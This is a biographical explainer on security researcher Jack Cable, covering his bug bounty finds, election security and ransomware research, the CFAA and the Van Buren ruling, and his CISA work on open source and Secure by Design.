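# Jack Cable: from teenage bug bounty hunter to CISA adviser and AI security founder

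## How did Cable become known as a hacker, and what makes such hacking lawful?

Jack Cable is an American security researcher. In 2017, at 17, he won Hack the Air Force, a contest in which the US military paid outsiders to find flaws in its websites. He later worked on election security, advised a Senate committee and became a senior technical adviser at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Since 2025 he has run Corridor, a company that secures code written with AI. *Jack Cable*, a biographical page from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists most of these posts, but it is not an independent account because he advises the think tank.

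A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend, such as read another customer's files. Looking for one can involve the same steps as an attack, so organisations that want outsiders to help use two arrangements to set out what is allowed. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published promise about how outsiders may test an organisation's systems and report flaws, with or without payment. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, within stated rules.

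The Defense Digital Service, a technology team inside the Pentagon, launched the federal government's first bug bounty in 2016, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for clients, handled the early military contests. The Defense Department's first disclosure policy gave people a permanent route for reporting flaws in its public websites.

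### A payment of less than nothing

Cable found his first vulnerability by accident in late 2015, according to johnk's *Interview with Hack the Air Force Winner, @CableJ* on HackerOne's site. He discovered that he could send other users of a financial site a negative amount of money. He named the site as ChangeTip, a Bitcoin service, in Defense One's *Meet the 17-Year-Old Who Hacked the Air Force*.

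Suppose Ann has 50 units in her account and Ben has 100. To make a payment, the program subtracts the amount from the sender's balance and adds it to the receiver's.

| | Ann (sender) | Ben (receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 100 |
| If Ann sends 30 | 20 | 130 |
| If Ann sends −30 | 80 | 70 |

Subtracting −30 adds 30, so in the last row Ann has taken Ben's money without any action by him. The code is missing a simple check that the amount is greater than zero. A programmer worried about theft would probably have checked that the sender could afford the payment, but this transfer would pass that test because 50 is more than −30. ChangeTip's code may have differed in detail, but Cable's description fits this arithmetic.

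He told Defense One that the trick gave him "an infinite amount of money", which is imprecise. The two balances still add up to 150, so Ann can take only what other people have, unless the site also lets balances fall below zero. Cable reported the flaw, and ChangeTip, which ran a bug bounty, paid him. This account comes from Cable himself, though he has told it consistently.

### Hack the Air Force

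Cable was 16 when he was invited to the Pentagon's first bug bounty, he recalled years later (Cable, in *Meet the 2022 Fellows*). He also took part in the Army's contest. The Air Force held its contest from 30 May to 23 June 2017. It was open to vetted security specialists from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the targets were public websites (Gulick, *Do you have what it takes to 'Hack the Air Force'?*). Military members and government civilians could take part but could not collect a bounty.

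The Air Force announced the results in August. Frank (2017), in *Hack the Air Force results released*, reported 207 valid vulnerabilities, and Kerner (2017), in *Hack the Air Force Bug Bounty Program Finds 207 Vulnerabilities*, reported $133,400 in payments. According to Sheridan (2017), in *White Hats Take Aim in 'Hack the Air Force' Bug Bounty Program*, there were 272 vetted participants, and only nine of the flaws were of high or critical severity. The first valid report arrived in under a minute. An unnamed 17-year-old submitted 30 valid reports, about one in seven of the total, and earned more than anyone else.

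Cable found 30 vulnerabilities in the Air Force's systems, a figure he later confirmed to IBTimes UK after it published *US Air Force got hacked by this 17-year-old teen*. He added that not all of them were critical, and corrected the article's claim that the top hackers had won hundreds of thousands of dollars. Defense One put his count at "more than 30". *This 17-year-old hacked the Air Force* (Johnson and Schwab, 2017), an interview for the radio programme Marketplace, quotes him as saying he found 40, in a field of 600. My guess is that the larger count may include reports that the Air Force rejected or had already received from someone else. The 600 probably refers to people invited rather than people who took part.

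Sheridan reports payments of $100 to $5,000 per flaw, while the Daily Caller News Foundation reports $1,000 to $5,000. The lower minimum is much more likely, since C4ISRNET's *Hackers discover hundreds of vulnerabilities in Air Force domains* (2017) gives an average of $644.

Cable told Marketplace that his favourite find was an "XML external entities" vulnerability. XML is a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. An XML document can define a short name, called an entity, which the program reading the document replaces with longer text. If the entity is external, the program fetches that text from an address given in the document. If a website accepts XML from strangers and leaves this feature on, a stranger can choose the address that the web server fetches from. The server may be able to reach files and machines that nobody outside the organisation can.

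In this case, Cable supplied an address and saw the application make a request to it. After a few more hours of work, he turned this into remote code execution, which let him run his own commands on the server. He could then read all the user data on the website and change whatever he liked. The usual remedy is to configure the software that reads XML to ignore external entities.

He also found an administration panel that outsiders could reach. An attacker could have used it to upload files and alter a military website, according to Defense One.

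### The Pentagon and Stanford

After the contest, Cable wanted to work for the Defense Digital Service and the team wanted him, but hiring him took eight months and about 200 hours of staff time. *DDS* (Brady, Carter and Ellsworth, 2019), a short chapter in a Pentagon study of software, describes the process without naming him, but the age, the 30 reports, the place on *Time* magazine's list of influential teenagers and the move to Stanford all match. Personnel officials twice rejected his résumé. A five-page version then qualified him for a grade paying less than $16 an hour, and the officials would not accept a memo from technical staff explaining his experience. Senior Pentagon leaders ordered the hire, based on his original one-page résumé, only when a private employer was about to recruit him. He started in the summer of 2018.

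Brady and colleagues write that he found numerous vulnerabilities that summer but do not describe any. He made a better documented find that October, while still with the team and in his first year at Stanford University. C4ISRNET's *How one teenager took out a secure Pentagon file sharing site* (2019) describes it, relying mostly on Kris Johnson, who directed the Pentagon's disclosure programme. The Army ran a site that some 600,000 people used to send files too large for email. Each package of files had a reference number in its web address. The site did not check whether the person requesting a package was entitled to it, so an attacker could try one number after another and download other people's files. Some of those files could have held personal or health information.

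Johnson's team rated the flaw critical, and the site went offline on 1 November. It came back around mid-February. Johnson said the site closed because core parts needed rebuilding, while the Army said it stayed down because of problems with "sustainment and maintenance". Both explanations could be partly true. Later testing found that nobody had exploited the flaw.

Cable received no money for this report because he submitted it through the disclosure programme, which awards reputation points instead. A good score can earn a hacker an invitation to a paid contest.

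Stanford's information security office had meanwhile approached Cable about starting its own bug bounty. The programme opened on 19 January 2019 with a hackathon at which students found more than 20 flaws across 13 university websites, as reported in The Stanford Daily's *Bug Bounty Program hosts inaugural hackathon in effort to bolster Stanford security* (2019). Some profiles call Cable the programme's founder, but "helped to start" is safer because the office approached him.

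Under the terms in Stanford's *Bug Bounty*, only students, postdoctoral researchers and full-time employees may take part. They may test listed systems, without automated scanners, and must stop and report at once if they run into sensitive personal data. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, from $50 to $1,000 depending on severity. External entity flaws, the kind Cable found at the Air Force, rate as high to critical. *Students Invited to Hunt Down Online Vulnerabilities on Stanford Systems* (Schaffhauser, 2019) noted that the rewards at launch were Amazon gift cards.

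Stanford also has a separate disclosure policy, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. People who notice a flaw during normal use can report it with legal protection, but the university offers no reward and requires written permission before anyone actively searches for flaws.

Michael Tran Duff, the university's chief information security officer, called the bounty "a resounding success" and credited Cable's guidance, in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford student who recovered $27,000 for ransomware victims talks ethical hacking* (2021). He said several other universities had used it as a model. Duff was judging his own office's programme, and the numbers are modest. Stanford's page, with a leaderboard last updated in May 2024, shows 109 submissions and $13,835 in rewards. Stanford paid more than $5,000 of that in the first week. Students may have quickly found the easy bugs or lost interest,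 but the totals aren't enough to tell.

### Do hundreds of testers beat one firm?

Cable argued in a 2017 Defense One interview that hundreds of people will try "tons of different ways" into a website, while a security firm might use only a few methods. The Air Force results give this some support, since outsiders found 207 flaws in sites the service's own staff already tested. The 33 participants from outside the United States, whom earlier contests would have excluded, found 50 of the flaws.

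But the contest had no comparison group, in the sense of a firm working on the same sites for the same money. It is also not obvious that the hundreds mattered. Just over 50 people earned bounties, according to johnk, in *Aim High...Find, Fix, Win!*, and one teenager found a seventh of the flaws. Later rounds used far smaller groups, as the figures in HackerOne's *Over 460 Vulnerabilities Resolved in Tenth Bug Bounty Challenge* (2020) show:

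| Air Force contest | Hackers | Valid flaws | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, mid-2017 | 272 | 207 | $133,400 |
| Second, January 2018 | 27 | 106 | $103,883 |
| Third, late 2018 | 30 | over 120 | over $130,000 |
| Fourth, late 2019 | 60 | over 460 | over $290,000 |

Hackers in the second contest found an average of about four flaws each, compared with fewer than one in the first. So a large open contest may be useful partly because it identifies the good hackers, after which a few dozen of them are enough.

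Hackers found flaws in every contest, but the table cannot show whether the Air Force was becoming more secure, because the targets changed. The third contest, for instance, covered applications that the service had recently moved to a cloud system, according to Air Force Reserve Command. A bounty removes individual flaws from existing software, but it prevents new ones only if programmers learn from the reports.

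Cable said in 2017 that any website would have vulnerabilities, however secure. In EdTech's *Q&A* (2020), he said that many of the flaws he found at Stanford came from software sold to hundreds or thousands of schools by vendors that lacked incentives to make it secure. Reporting such a flaw to Stanford helps Stanford, but whether other schools benefit depends on the vendor. Cable's later government work would address how to prevent such flaws.

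### Permission and the anti-hacking law

Cable told Marketplace that people who exploit the flaws they find could be jailed or sued. People who only report flaws run some risk too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal anti-hacking law of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and it has no general exception for people who mean well. A bounty hunter's work is lawful mainly because the computer's owner has given permission.

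Organisations give that permission in a clause known as a safe harbour. Stanford, for example, declares that research within its programme's terms is authorised under the CFAA, and promises not to sue or discipline the researcher. Researchers who break the terms lose this protection.

In 2020 the Supreme Court took up a dispute over how far the law should reach. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had taken a bribe to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The government argued that using it for an improper purpose exceeded his authorised access. This reading worried security researchers because it might make breaking a website's written terms a federal crime. The digital-rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) pointed out that their work often involves getting around such terms. In a brief supporting Van Buren, EFF and a group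 of researchers used a company called Voatz as an example.

Voatz, which makes a smartphone voting app, answered with its own brief on 3 September 2020. Its *Statement on Amicus Brief* summarises the argument that an owner may set conditions for entering a computer system, just as it may for a building. For example, a visitor on a tour of a nuclear power plant who sneaks into the control room is trespassing. Voatz also argued that during a live election, staff cannot easily tell a friendly intruder from a hostile one and have more important work to do. It said researchers who want to help already have lawful ways to do so, including bug bounties, consulting work and replicas of the live system. Voatz concluded that the law did not need to be narrowed.

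The point about live elections is fair, but the argument is weak in letting the owner decide what counts as authorised, and Voatz's critics said the company had shown how an owner could abuse that power. Cable organised their reply, according to one signatory (Pfefferkorn (2020), in *The Importance of Protecting Good-Faith Security Research*). *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (Cable and co-signatories, 2020) notes that Voatz referred a student to state authorities in 2019 over testing of its system, although its bounty rules at the time offered a safe harbour. Voatz said the student had not sought prior authorisation. The letter answers that a public bounty requires none, and that Voatz rewrote its rules to exclude the student's activity after the case became public.

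Their other example was a group of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had found serious flaws in the Voatz app. The researchers took apart only the app, never touched the company's servers, and reported through CISA before publishing. Voatz still called the work unauthorised, even though Trail of Bits, a security firm it had hired, confirmed the findings.

Cable and his co-signatories also explained why safe harbours could not solve the problem alone. A company may break its promise, and even a promise it keeps does not bind the vendors whose software or servers the company relies on. On the broad reading of the CFAA, a researcher who missed one condition of a disclosure policy might also have committed a crime while doing testing that the policy invited.

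The letter, dated 14 September, was signed by 76 people, including Cable and Jim Langevin, a member of Congress, and by one organisation, the Center for Democracy & Technology. Some of the individuals signed on behalf of their employers. The signatories included people with a stake in the issue, such as the heads of Trail of Bits and Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties, and a founder of HackerOne. CyberScoop's *Voatz urges Supreme Court to not protect ethical research from prosecution* reports that HackerOne had cut ties with Voatz that March over Voatz's hostility to researchers.

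On 3 June 2021 the Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* explains that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion set up a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either may or may not enter a computer system or a particular area within it. Someone who is allowed in does not commit a crime under the CFAA by entering with a bad motive. Van Buren was entitled to look up licence plates, so he did not violate the Act by taking a bribe to do it. Barrett noted that the government's reading could have made it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook.

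Cable's letter had supported this side, but there is no evidence that it affected the result. SC Magazine's *Cyber leaders urge SCOTUS to narrow CFAA scope* called it a formal letter to the court, but the docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nathan Van Buren, Petitioner v. United States* (2019), lists Voatz's brief and not the letter. The letter also expressly repeated arguments that others, including the law professor Orin Kerr, had already filed. Barrett cited Kerr's work five times, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

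The ruling helped researchers, but the Court did not decide whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or can be a written rule, so a bounty's list of forbidden systems might still count. Someone who uses a flaw to get past a closed gate without permission is still in legal trouble. Downloading strangers' packages from the Army's file-sharing site would be an obvious case.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. Finding flaws in order to extort the owner did not qualify. The policy did not change the Act, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also did not affect civil suits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging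 Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a company in Voatz's position could still sue a researcher.

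## What did he do about election security and ransomware?

In the autumn of 2018, Cable had just started at Stanford and wanted an absentee ballot for the midterm elections, which were less than two months away. He tried to register to vote in Chicago through an online form, but it returned an error message. He checked his entries and saw that he had typed a stray quotation mark into his home address, according to The Atlantic (2020).

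Many websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL, which uses quotation marks to show where a piece of text begins and ends. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. If a visitor types Austen, the site builds this command:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

If the visitor types O'Brien, the command becomes:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'`

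The database treats the second quotation mark as the end of the name. The leftover letters are not a valid command, so it returns an error. The error suggests that the site pastes whatever people type straight into its commands. An attacker can type a quotation mark followed by a working command, and the database may run it. This is called SQL injection, and it can let the attacker read or change the records. The usual fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

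Cable told Vamosi (2021) in *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that the registration system had a "pretty bad" SQL injection vulnerability. An error after entering a quotation mark is only a clue to such a flaw, because it can have harmless causes. The Atlantic called the flaws "the most basic lapses in cybersecurity", in a passage DevNull127 quotes in *The Atlantic Warns About 2020 Election Security Holes and Possible Russian Interference*.

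Cable was especially worried because Russian hackers had used SQL injection against Illinois's voter registration system in 2016. He told Vamosi that the flaw was apparently still unpatched two years later, but he had probably found a different SQL injection flaw, since the form he
 found it in belonged to Chicago's Board of Elections rather than the state.

Cable didn't know whom to warn, so he tried the governor's office and some members of Congress before CISA helped him reach the right people. Officials in Chicago and the governor's office took most of a semester to notice his warnings and repair their websites, according to an excerpt from The Atlantic on Election Law Blog. A disclosure policy would have told him where to send his report. He reportedly later found severe flaws in several other states' election systems, but these findings are much less well documented than the Chicago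 case.

### Scanning from the outside

In early 2020 Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who taught at Stanford, offered the Department of Homeland Security a group of undergraduates to look for bugs before the election. He described them as "talent, but unrefined talent". The department accepted the group, which included Cable. Cable says he worked at CISA as an election security adviser from June 2020 to January 2021.

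American states run their own elections and often leave much of the work to counties or towns. Cable said there were about 8,000 local election jurisdictions, some with a staff of five and a part-time IT specialist. His main project was Crossfeed, an open-source tool to help these jurisdictions, which he had started building at the Defense Digital Service.

Crossfeed maps what an organisation has on the internet and looks for signs of known flaws. It collects information from web pages and outside data services, according to Route Fifty's *CISA ‘hypervigilant’ on election cybersecurity*. One such service is Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. If a county's server shows that it runs an old software version with a published vulnerability, Crossfeed can flag it. It can also find a website that the county set up years ago and forgot. The scanning is passive, meaning that it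 relies on what any outsider could see and does not try to break in.

Passive scanning can wrongly flag a server as vulnerable based on its version number, because the county may have applied a fix that leaves the number unchanged. It can also miss flaws, and probably would have missed the one in Chicago, since someone has to type a quotation mark into the form to see the error. It can't inspect equipment that is not connected to the internet, or tell whether an intruder is already inside a network.

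Many CISA services required states and counties to sign up, which small offices rarely had the staff to do. But CISA ran Crossfeed for states and counties unless they objected, and contacted them if it found something urgent. Cable told Vamosi that nobody opted out and that everyone found value in it. The lack of opt-outs is weak evidence that everyone found it valuable, because an office that never read the notice would not have opted out either.

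According to Cable's own biography, the programme assessed all 50 states and over 2,500 counties before the 2020 election. That would be about four-fifths of the country's counties, but less than a third of its 8,000 election jurisdictions. CISA sounded more modest at the time. Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA ‘passive’ scanning pilot for election systems aims to find unpatched vulnerabilities* reported that Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, said it was working with state officials who had "encouraged" the scanning, and that CISA had no plans to "scale up" Crossfeed that year. The article called the pilot's information actionable but limited.

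These accounts may be compatible. Once someone has a list of county websites, looking up 2,500 takes little more work than looking up 50, so a small pilot could have covered many counties without examining each one closely. But Cable is the only source for the county figure. Vamosi partly credits tools such as Crossfeed for the security of the 2020 election, but neither he nor Cable says how many flaws Crossfeed found or how many the counties fixed.

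Cable also advised voting equipment makers through the IT-ISAC, an industry body in which technology companies share information about threats. A speaker biography from USENIX, a computing association, lists him as a member of an IT-ISAC advisory committee that helped vendors set up vulnerability disclosure policies. In his own biography, Cable says his advice led to the first such policies for voting machines. His membership is plausible, but it is hard to judge from outside how much he influenced the policies. During this period he also organised the letter against Voatz, which he says Van Buren's lawyers cited in their reply brief.

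### Research at Stanford

In a conference talk, *The Full Stack Problem of Election Security*, Cable (2021) treated attacks on voter databases, leaks of stolen campaign documents and disinformation as parts of the same problem. He tracked disinformation as a research assistant at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which Stamos ran. He was still a researcher there in May 2021, according to Mattingly (2021) in *The DOD’s SWAT Team of Nerds*. None of these biographies credits him with a particular finding or report, so his part in the observatory's work is unclear.

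Cable and Andrés Fábrega were joint first authors of *A Systematization of Voter Registration Security*, written with Sunoo Park and Michael Specter, which organises existing knowledge about the field rather than reporting one experiment. The same four researchers returned to the subject years later in *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025). They argued that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to how these systems keep voters' data secure and accurate, and proposed using cryptography to make the systems verifiable, which could help officials and the public detect problems.

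Cable's other Stanford paper was about cloud storage. Companies such as Amazon rent out online containers for files, called buckets, and the customer chooses each bucket's name. If the customer sets the permissions wrongly, anyone who guesses the name can list the files, and sometimes delete them. There are roughly 10^101 possible names, too many to try them all, so in *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) guessed names the way attackers guess passwords.

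They began by collecting the names of 532,284 existing buckets from records of internet traffic, a search engine and public code. Five patterns accounted for 60% of the names. The best of their five guessing programs split the names into pieces, such as words and numbers, and counted how often each piece and each pattern occurred. It then filled common patterns with common pieces. For example, if it had seen "acme-photos-2019" and "bolt-backup-2020", it might try "acme-backup-2020". The team checked whether each guess existed and used any hits to train the next round of guesses.

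An earlier scanner guessed valid names more often (4.6% of the time, against 2% for the new program), but nearly all of them were only three or four characters long. The new program found 1.4 times as many buckets with sensitive files and 2.4 times as many with dangerous permissions. Some of this lead may come from extra time, because the paper lists six weeks of collection for the new program and one month for the old one.

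The team examined 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. About 173,000 let anyone list their contents. The paper gives this as 13%, but the two numbers work out to about 8%. Of these public buckets, 10.6% appeared to hold sensitive data, including about 14,400 private cryptographic keys and 683,000 database dumps. The researchers judged this from file names and did not open the files, so some may have been harmless. Others clearly weren't, such as the more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports, that a travel agency had exposed.

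To see whether attackers were also looking for insecure buckets, the team set up 35 with each provider. Strangers visited within 24 hours. Amazon took four months to warn the team about its buckets, and the other two providers sent no warning. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes a later experiment with hundreds of decoy buckets, which found that uninvited visitors discover public buckets by guessing their exact names.

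Warnings often did little good. Strangers had already left messages in 4,769 public buckets telling the owners that anyone could write files to them, and 46% of those owners kept uploading files. Cable and his colleagues reported ten serious exposures. Six of the organisations replied, but five of the ten buckets stayed public. One organisation that didn't reply was a defence contractor, even though it had a vulnerability disclosure policy.

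The team released its tool to the public, which could help attackers as well as defenders. They responded that the tool needs good training data, and two of their main sources gave free access only to verified academics. That raises the cost for criminals but would not stop a well-funded group.

### Qlocker

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2021 a strain called Qlocker hit storage devices made by QNAP. The attackers moved people's files into password-protected archives and charged 0.01 Bitcoin, about $550, for the password. One victim, a doctor who was a friend of Cable's family, called him for help.

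Victims had to visit the criminals' payment site, send the money and enter the transaction ID, a string of digits and letters that identifies a payment in Bitcoin's public ledger. Cable first tried an ID from someone else's payment, but the site rejected it as already used. He then capitalized one letter in the ID, and the site gave him the password.

He thought the site was making two checks that treated upper and lower case differently. The first compared the ID with a list of used ones and treated "b" and "B" as different, so the altered ID looked new. The second looked up the payment in the ledger, where case makes no difference, and found the original payment. The Stanford Daily reported that he had changed a letter in a Bitcoin address, but it was almost certainly the transaction ID, since BleepingComputer's report at the time, *Massive Qlocker Ransomware Attack Uses 7zip To Encrypt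 QNAP Devices* (2021), agrees with his account.

Cable offered help on Twitter without explaining the trick, so the criminals would not immediately learn of it. Within an hour he heard from about 50 people, and he retrieved their passwords himself. He and the security company Emsisoft were preparing to help many more by collecting victims' keys and then using the flaw on all of them at once. But the criminals fixed the flaw about two hours after he found it, and hundreds of people wrote to him too late.

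The widely repeated figure of $27,000 in savings is roughly 50 times the ransom, so it assumes everyone he helped would otherwise have paid. HotHardware's *QNAP Devices Held Hostage By Ransomware Gang Using 7Zip Archives* puts the number of victims at about 55. The gang took around $365,000 before shutting down, according to Bitdefender's *Ransomware gang shutters operations after making 365k in one month*, so Cable cost them perhaps 7% of their income. He didn't expect them to retaliate over such a small sum. The Secretary of Homeland Security publicly praised him as an example of what one person can do.

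### A public record of ransoms

In mid-2021 Cable launched Ransomwhere, a website that collects the Bitcoin addresses to which victims have sent ransoms. Victims often keep these payments secret, and the companies that trace them do not publish the addresses they find. Bitcoin's public ledger shows how much an address received and when, but not what the payments were for. People who submit a report must therefore name the type of ransomware and provide evidence of the demand, such as a screenshot. Someone reviews each report by hand before adding it.

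Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, analysed the early data, which covered 13,497 payments worth $101 million. They divided the criminals into two groups. Commodity ransomware usually comes from one person or a small team who attack widely and charge a fixed price. In ransomware as a service, developers license their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds.

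| | Commodity | As a service |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 71 | 16 |
| Bitcoin addresses | 161 | 7,160 |
| Payments | 4,799 | 8,698 |
| Total received | $5.5 million | $95.7 million |

The service groups typically used a new address for each victim and moved the payments within minutes or hours, which makes the money harder for police to recover. Commodity criminals reused addresses, in one case for 697 payments, and moved the money more slowly.

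The data are heavily skewed, however. Only 198 of the addresses came from public reports, though these accounted for most of the money. Most of the rest came from an earlier academic study. A single strain called Locky, active mainly in 2016 and 2017, accounts for 7,037 addresses, or 98% of the service addresses, so the findings about how quickly modern groups empty their addresses may largely describe Locky. Oosthoek and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is incomplete and may overrepresent another group, NetWalker, because they had fuller data on it. Victims who report are probably not typical either.

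### Conti's accounts

A leak in February 2022 offered a way around the shortage of reports. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher published internal chats from Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, labelled all 666 Bitcoin addresses in the chats according to their use, mostly for salaries and expenses. They then traced the money backwards to find ransoms. An address counted as a likely ransom payment if it met three conditions:

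- It had sent money, directly or indirectly, to an address in the leak.
- It had split its money in a round proportion, such as 20% and 80%, as a group and its affiliate would.
- Over 99% of its money had come from a reputable exchange or from one unidentified cluster of addresses that often funded ransoms.

This turned up 75 addresses that had received $83.9 million. The team attributed $57.4 million of that to Conti and the rest to its predecessor, Ryuk. Only 17 of the 32 Conti addresses they already knew about showed a split, so the method probably misses many payments. In the chats, Conti could also look like an ordinary business. One manager listed 81 staff with a monthly payroll of about $146,000, and some workers seem not to have known what their employer did.

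Gray and colleagues call Conti highly profitable, but the payments in their paper do not establish that it made a profit. They count $77.9 million in income against $31.2 million in expenses, and that income includes the affiliates' share. Conti most often kept 20%, which would leave it less than $16 million, about half its expenses. It may well have been profitable, since the tracing company Chainalysis estimated its proceeds at $180 million in 2021 alone.

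In *Showing the Receipts* (2024), Cable, Gray and McCoy concluded that the unidentified cluster probably belonged to a negotiator, a firm that bargains with the criminals and pays them on behalf of victims. A negotiator has less reason to hide where a payment came from than the criminals have to hide where it goes. By examining the cluster's payments, the researchers found 465 new ransom addresses that had received $401 million. They found another 256, which had received $276 million, by looking for similar behaviour near known ransom addresses. Together with Ransomwhere's data on service groups, these formed a public dataset covering $917 million in payments.

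They checked the results against labels from a tracing company whose data they had not used to find the addresses. Of 1,013 addresses, 94% had sent at least some money to destinations the company considered high-risk, and only eight had sent most of their money to low-risk ones. This is encouraging, but eight is not a full count of the errors, because other criminals also use high-risk services. On a stricter test, 76% of the addresses had sent money to known ransomware groups.

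The median payment in this dataset was $254,000, compared with $1,176 in the 2022 paper. Ransoms did grow, but much of the gap exists because the later paper left out commodity ransomware and, in its search of the negotiator's payments, anything below one Bitcoin. Neither median is a good estimate of what a typical victim pays.

### Krebs Stamos Group

Cable joined Krebs Stamos Group, a security consultancy, as a security architect in 2021. Chris Krebs, CISA's director during the 2020 election, founded it with Stamos, who later joined Cable at Corridor. Little is public about Cable's work for the firm. All three ransomware papers list him as an independent researcher, so they are not evidence of that work.

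## What did he do in the Senate and at CISA?

Cable moved into policy work in 2022 as a fellow of TechCongress, a programme that places people with technical backgrounds as staff in congressional offices. He joined the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee under its chairman, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. TechCongress lists his subjects as cybersecurity, misinformation and disinformation. His best-known work there was on open source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change under its licence.

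### A bill on open source software

The committee took up the subject because of Log4j, an open source component that many programs use to record events. In late 2021 the public learned that an attacker who got certain text into those records could make Log4j fetch and run code from the attacker's machine. Many organisations didn't know they were exposed, because Log4j came inside products they had bought. The flaw affected millions of computers, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Hawley Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Help Secure Open Source Software*.

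Peters and Rob Portman, the committee's senior Republican, held a hearing on Log4j and introduced a bill on 21 September 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Securing Open Source Software Act* (2022) would have required CISA to:

- publish a framework within a year for judging how risky an open source component is;
- use it within another year, and at least every two years after that, to assess and rank the components in federal agencies' software;
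- study whether it could do the same for critical infrastructure, with a voluntary trial if so;
- hire people with experience in open source communities, as far as practicable, and act as a public point of contact for them.

The framework would have covered a component's code, including any known unfixed flaws, as well as how widely people used the component and how many people maintained it. A component that half the government used but only one volunteer maintained would presumably have ranked near the top. CISA would have drawn partly on software bills of materials, which list the components in a product.

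The White House budget office would also have had to issue guidance to agencies on using open source software safely, and at least one agency would have tried out an office for it. These duties fell on the government, not on open source developers. Ranking components might have helped officials decide where to send money and people before another vulnerability like the one in Log4j, though it would not have fixed the components themselves.

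The committee approved the bill within a week. It reached the Senate's calendar on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and went no further, according to LegiScan's *Securing Open Source Software Act of 2022* (2022). Peters reintroduced it in 2023 with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. It reached the calendar again on 16 May, the last step listed in LegiScan's *Securing Open Source Software Act of 2023* (2023). CISA did publish open source guidance for agencies in July 2026, but under an executive order that President Biden signed and President Trump amended, according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*.

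In *Inside CISA*, a 2024 Intel podcast interview, Cable said he "wrote a bill called the Securing Open Source Software Act." The biography published with the interview calls him the principal author. This is plausible, since congressional staff do much of the drafting, but the official record lists only the senators. The claim rests on Cable's own account and biographies of him, and his biography at the Institute for Security and Technology omits it, crediting him only with advising Peters.

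### Back at CISA

CISA brought Cable back as a senior technical adviser in January 2023, weeks after the first bill died. According to his conference biography, he wrote CISA's Open Source Software Security Roadmap, published that year. One of its goals was to find out which open source components the country depends on, much as the bill would have required. Cable told Intel in 2024 that he didn't think anyone had very good data on this, and that CISA was running pilots to collect some from industrial systems.

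He also worked on package repositories, the online libraries from which programmers download ready-made components. Non-profits with little money run many of them, and an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can send malicious code to everyone who uses that maintainer's components. CISA and an industry group published security practices for repositories, such as requiring maintainers to log in with more than a password. Five major repositories announced steps in line with these practices.

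In March 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 people from open source communities to rehearse their response to a fictional vulnerability. About a month later, someone discovered a real backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool. Cable said the participants used the contacts they had made to share information and look for similar attacks. This is plausible, but he did not say whether they found any.

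### Fixing one form or a whole class

Most of his public work at CISA was on Secure by Design, an initiative the agency launched in April 2023 to ask software makers, rather than their customers, to take responsibility for security. Usually, a maker ships a product with flaws, issues fixes as people find the flaws, and leaves thousands of customers to install each fix in time. A small town or hospital may have nobody to do that, while the maker could have prevented the flaw once for everyone.

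SQL injection, the type of flaw Cable had reported in Chicago's voter registration system, is a good example. A programmer can fix one form by making it handle quotation marks safely, but has to do the same for each new form.

Suppose a product builds database commands in 500 places, and its programmers get each one right 99% of the time. On average, five places are still open to attack, and an attacker needs only one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 500 are safe is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

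The alternative is to enforce the usual fix, which keeps the visitor's text out of the command. Programmers call it a parametrised query, and a question mark holds the place of the text:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

A company can require parametrised queries everywhere by using a database tool that accepts nothing else and an automatic check that rejects code that bypasses the tool. This makes it very hard for even a tired or inexperienced programmer to introduce SQL injection by accident. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* recommends "consistently enforcing" parametrised queries for this reason.

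Cable told Intel that companies should make it hard for their developers to do the wrong thing, and gave Google as an example. The same reasoning led CISA to promote memory-safe programming languages, which prevent most mistakes that let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory. CISA and the FBI's list of "bad practices" includes starting a new product in a memory-unsafe language.

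He also wanted every programmer to learn at least enough security to know when to ask for help. He believed that none of the top 20 American universities required a security course for a computer science degree, and compared this to teaching civil engineers to build bridges while leaving safety optional.

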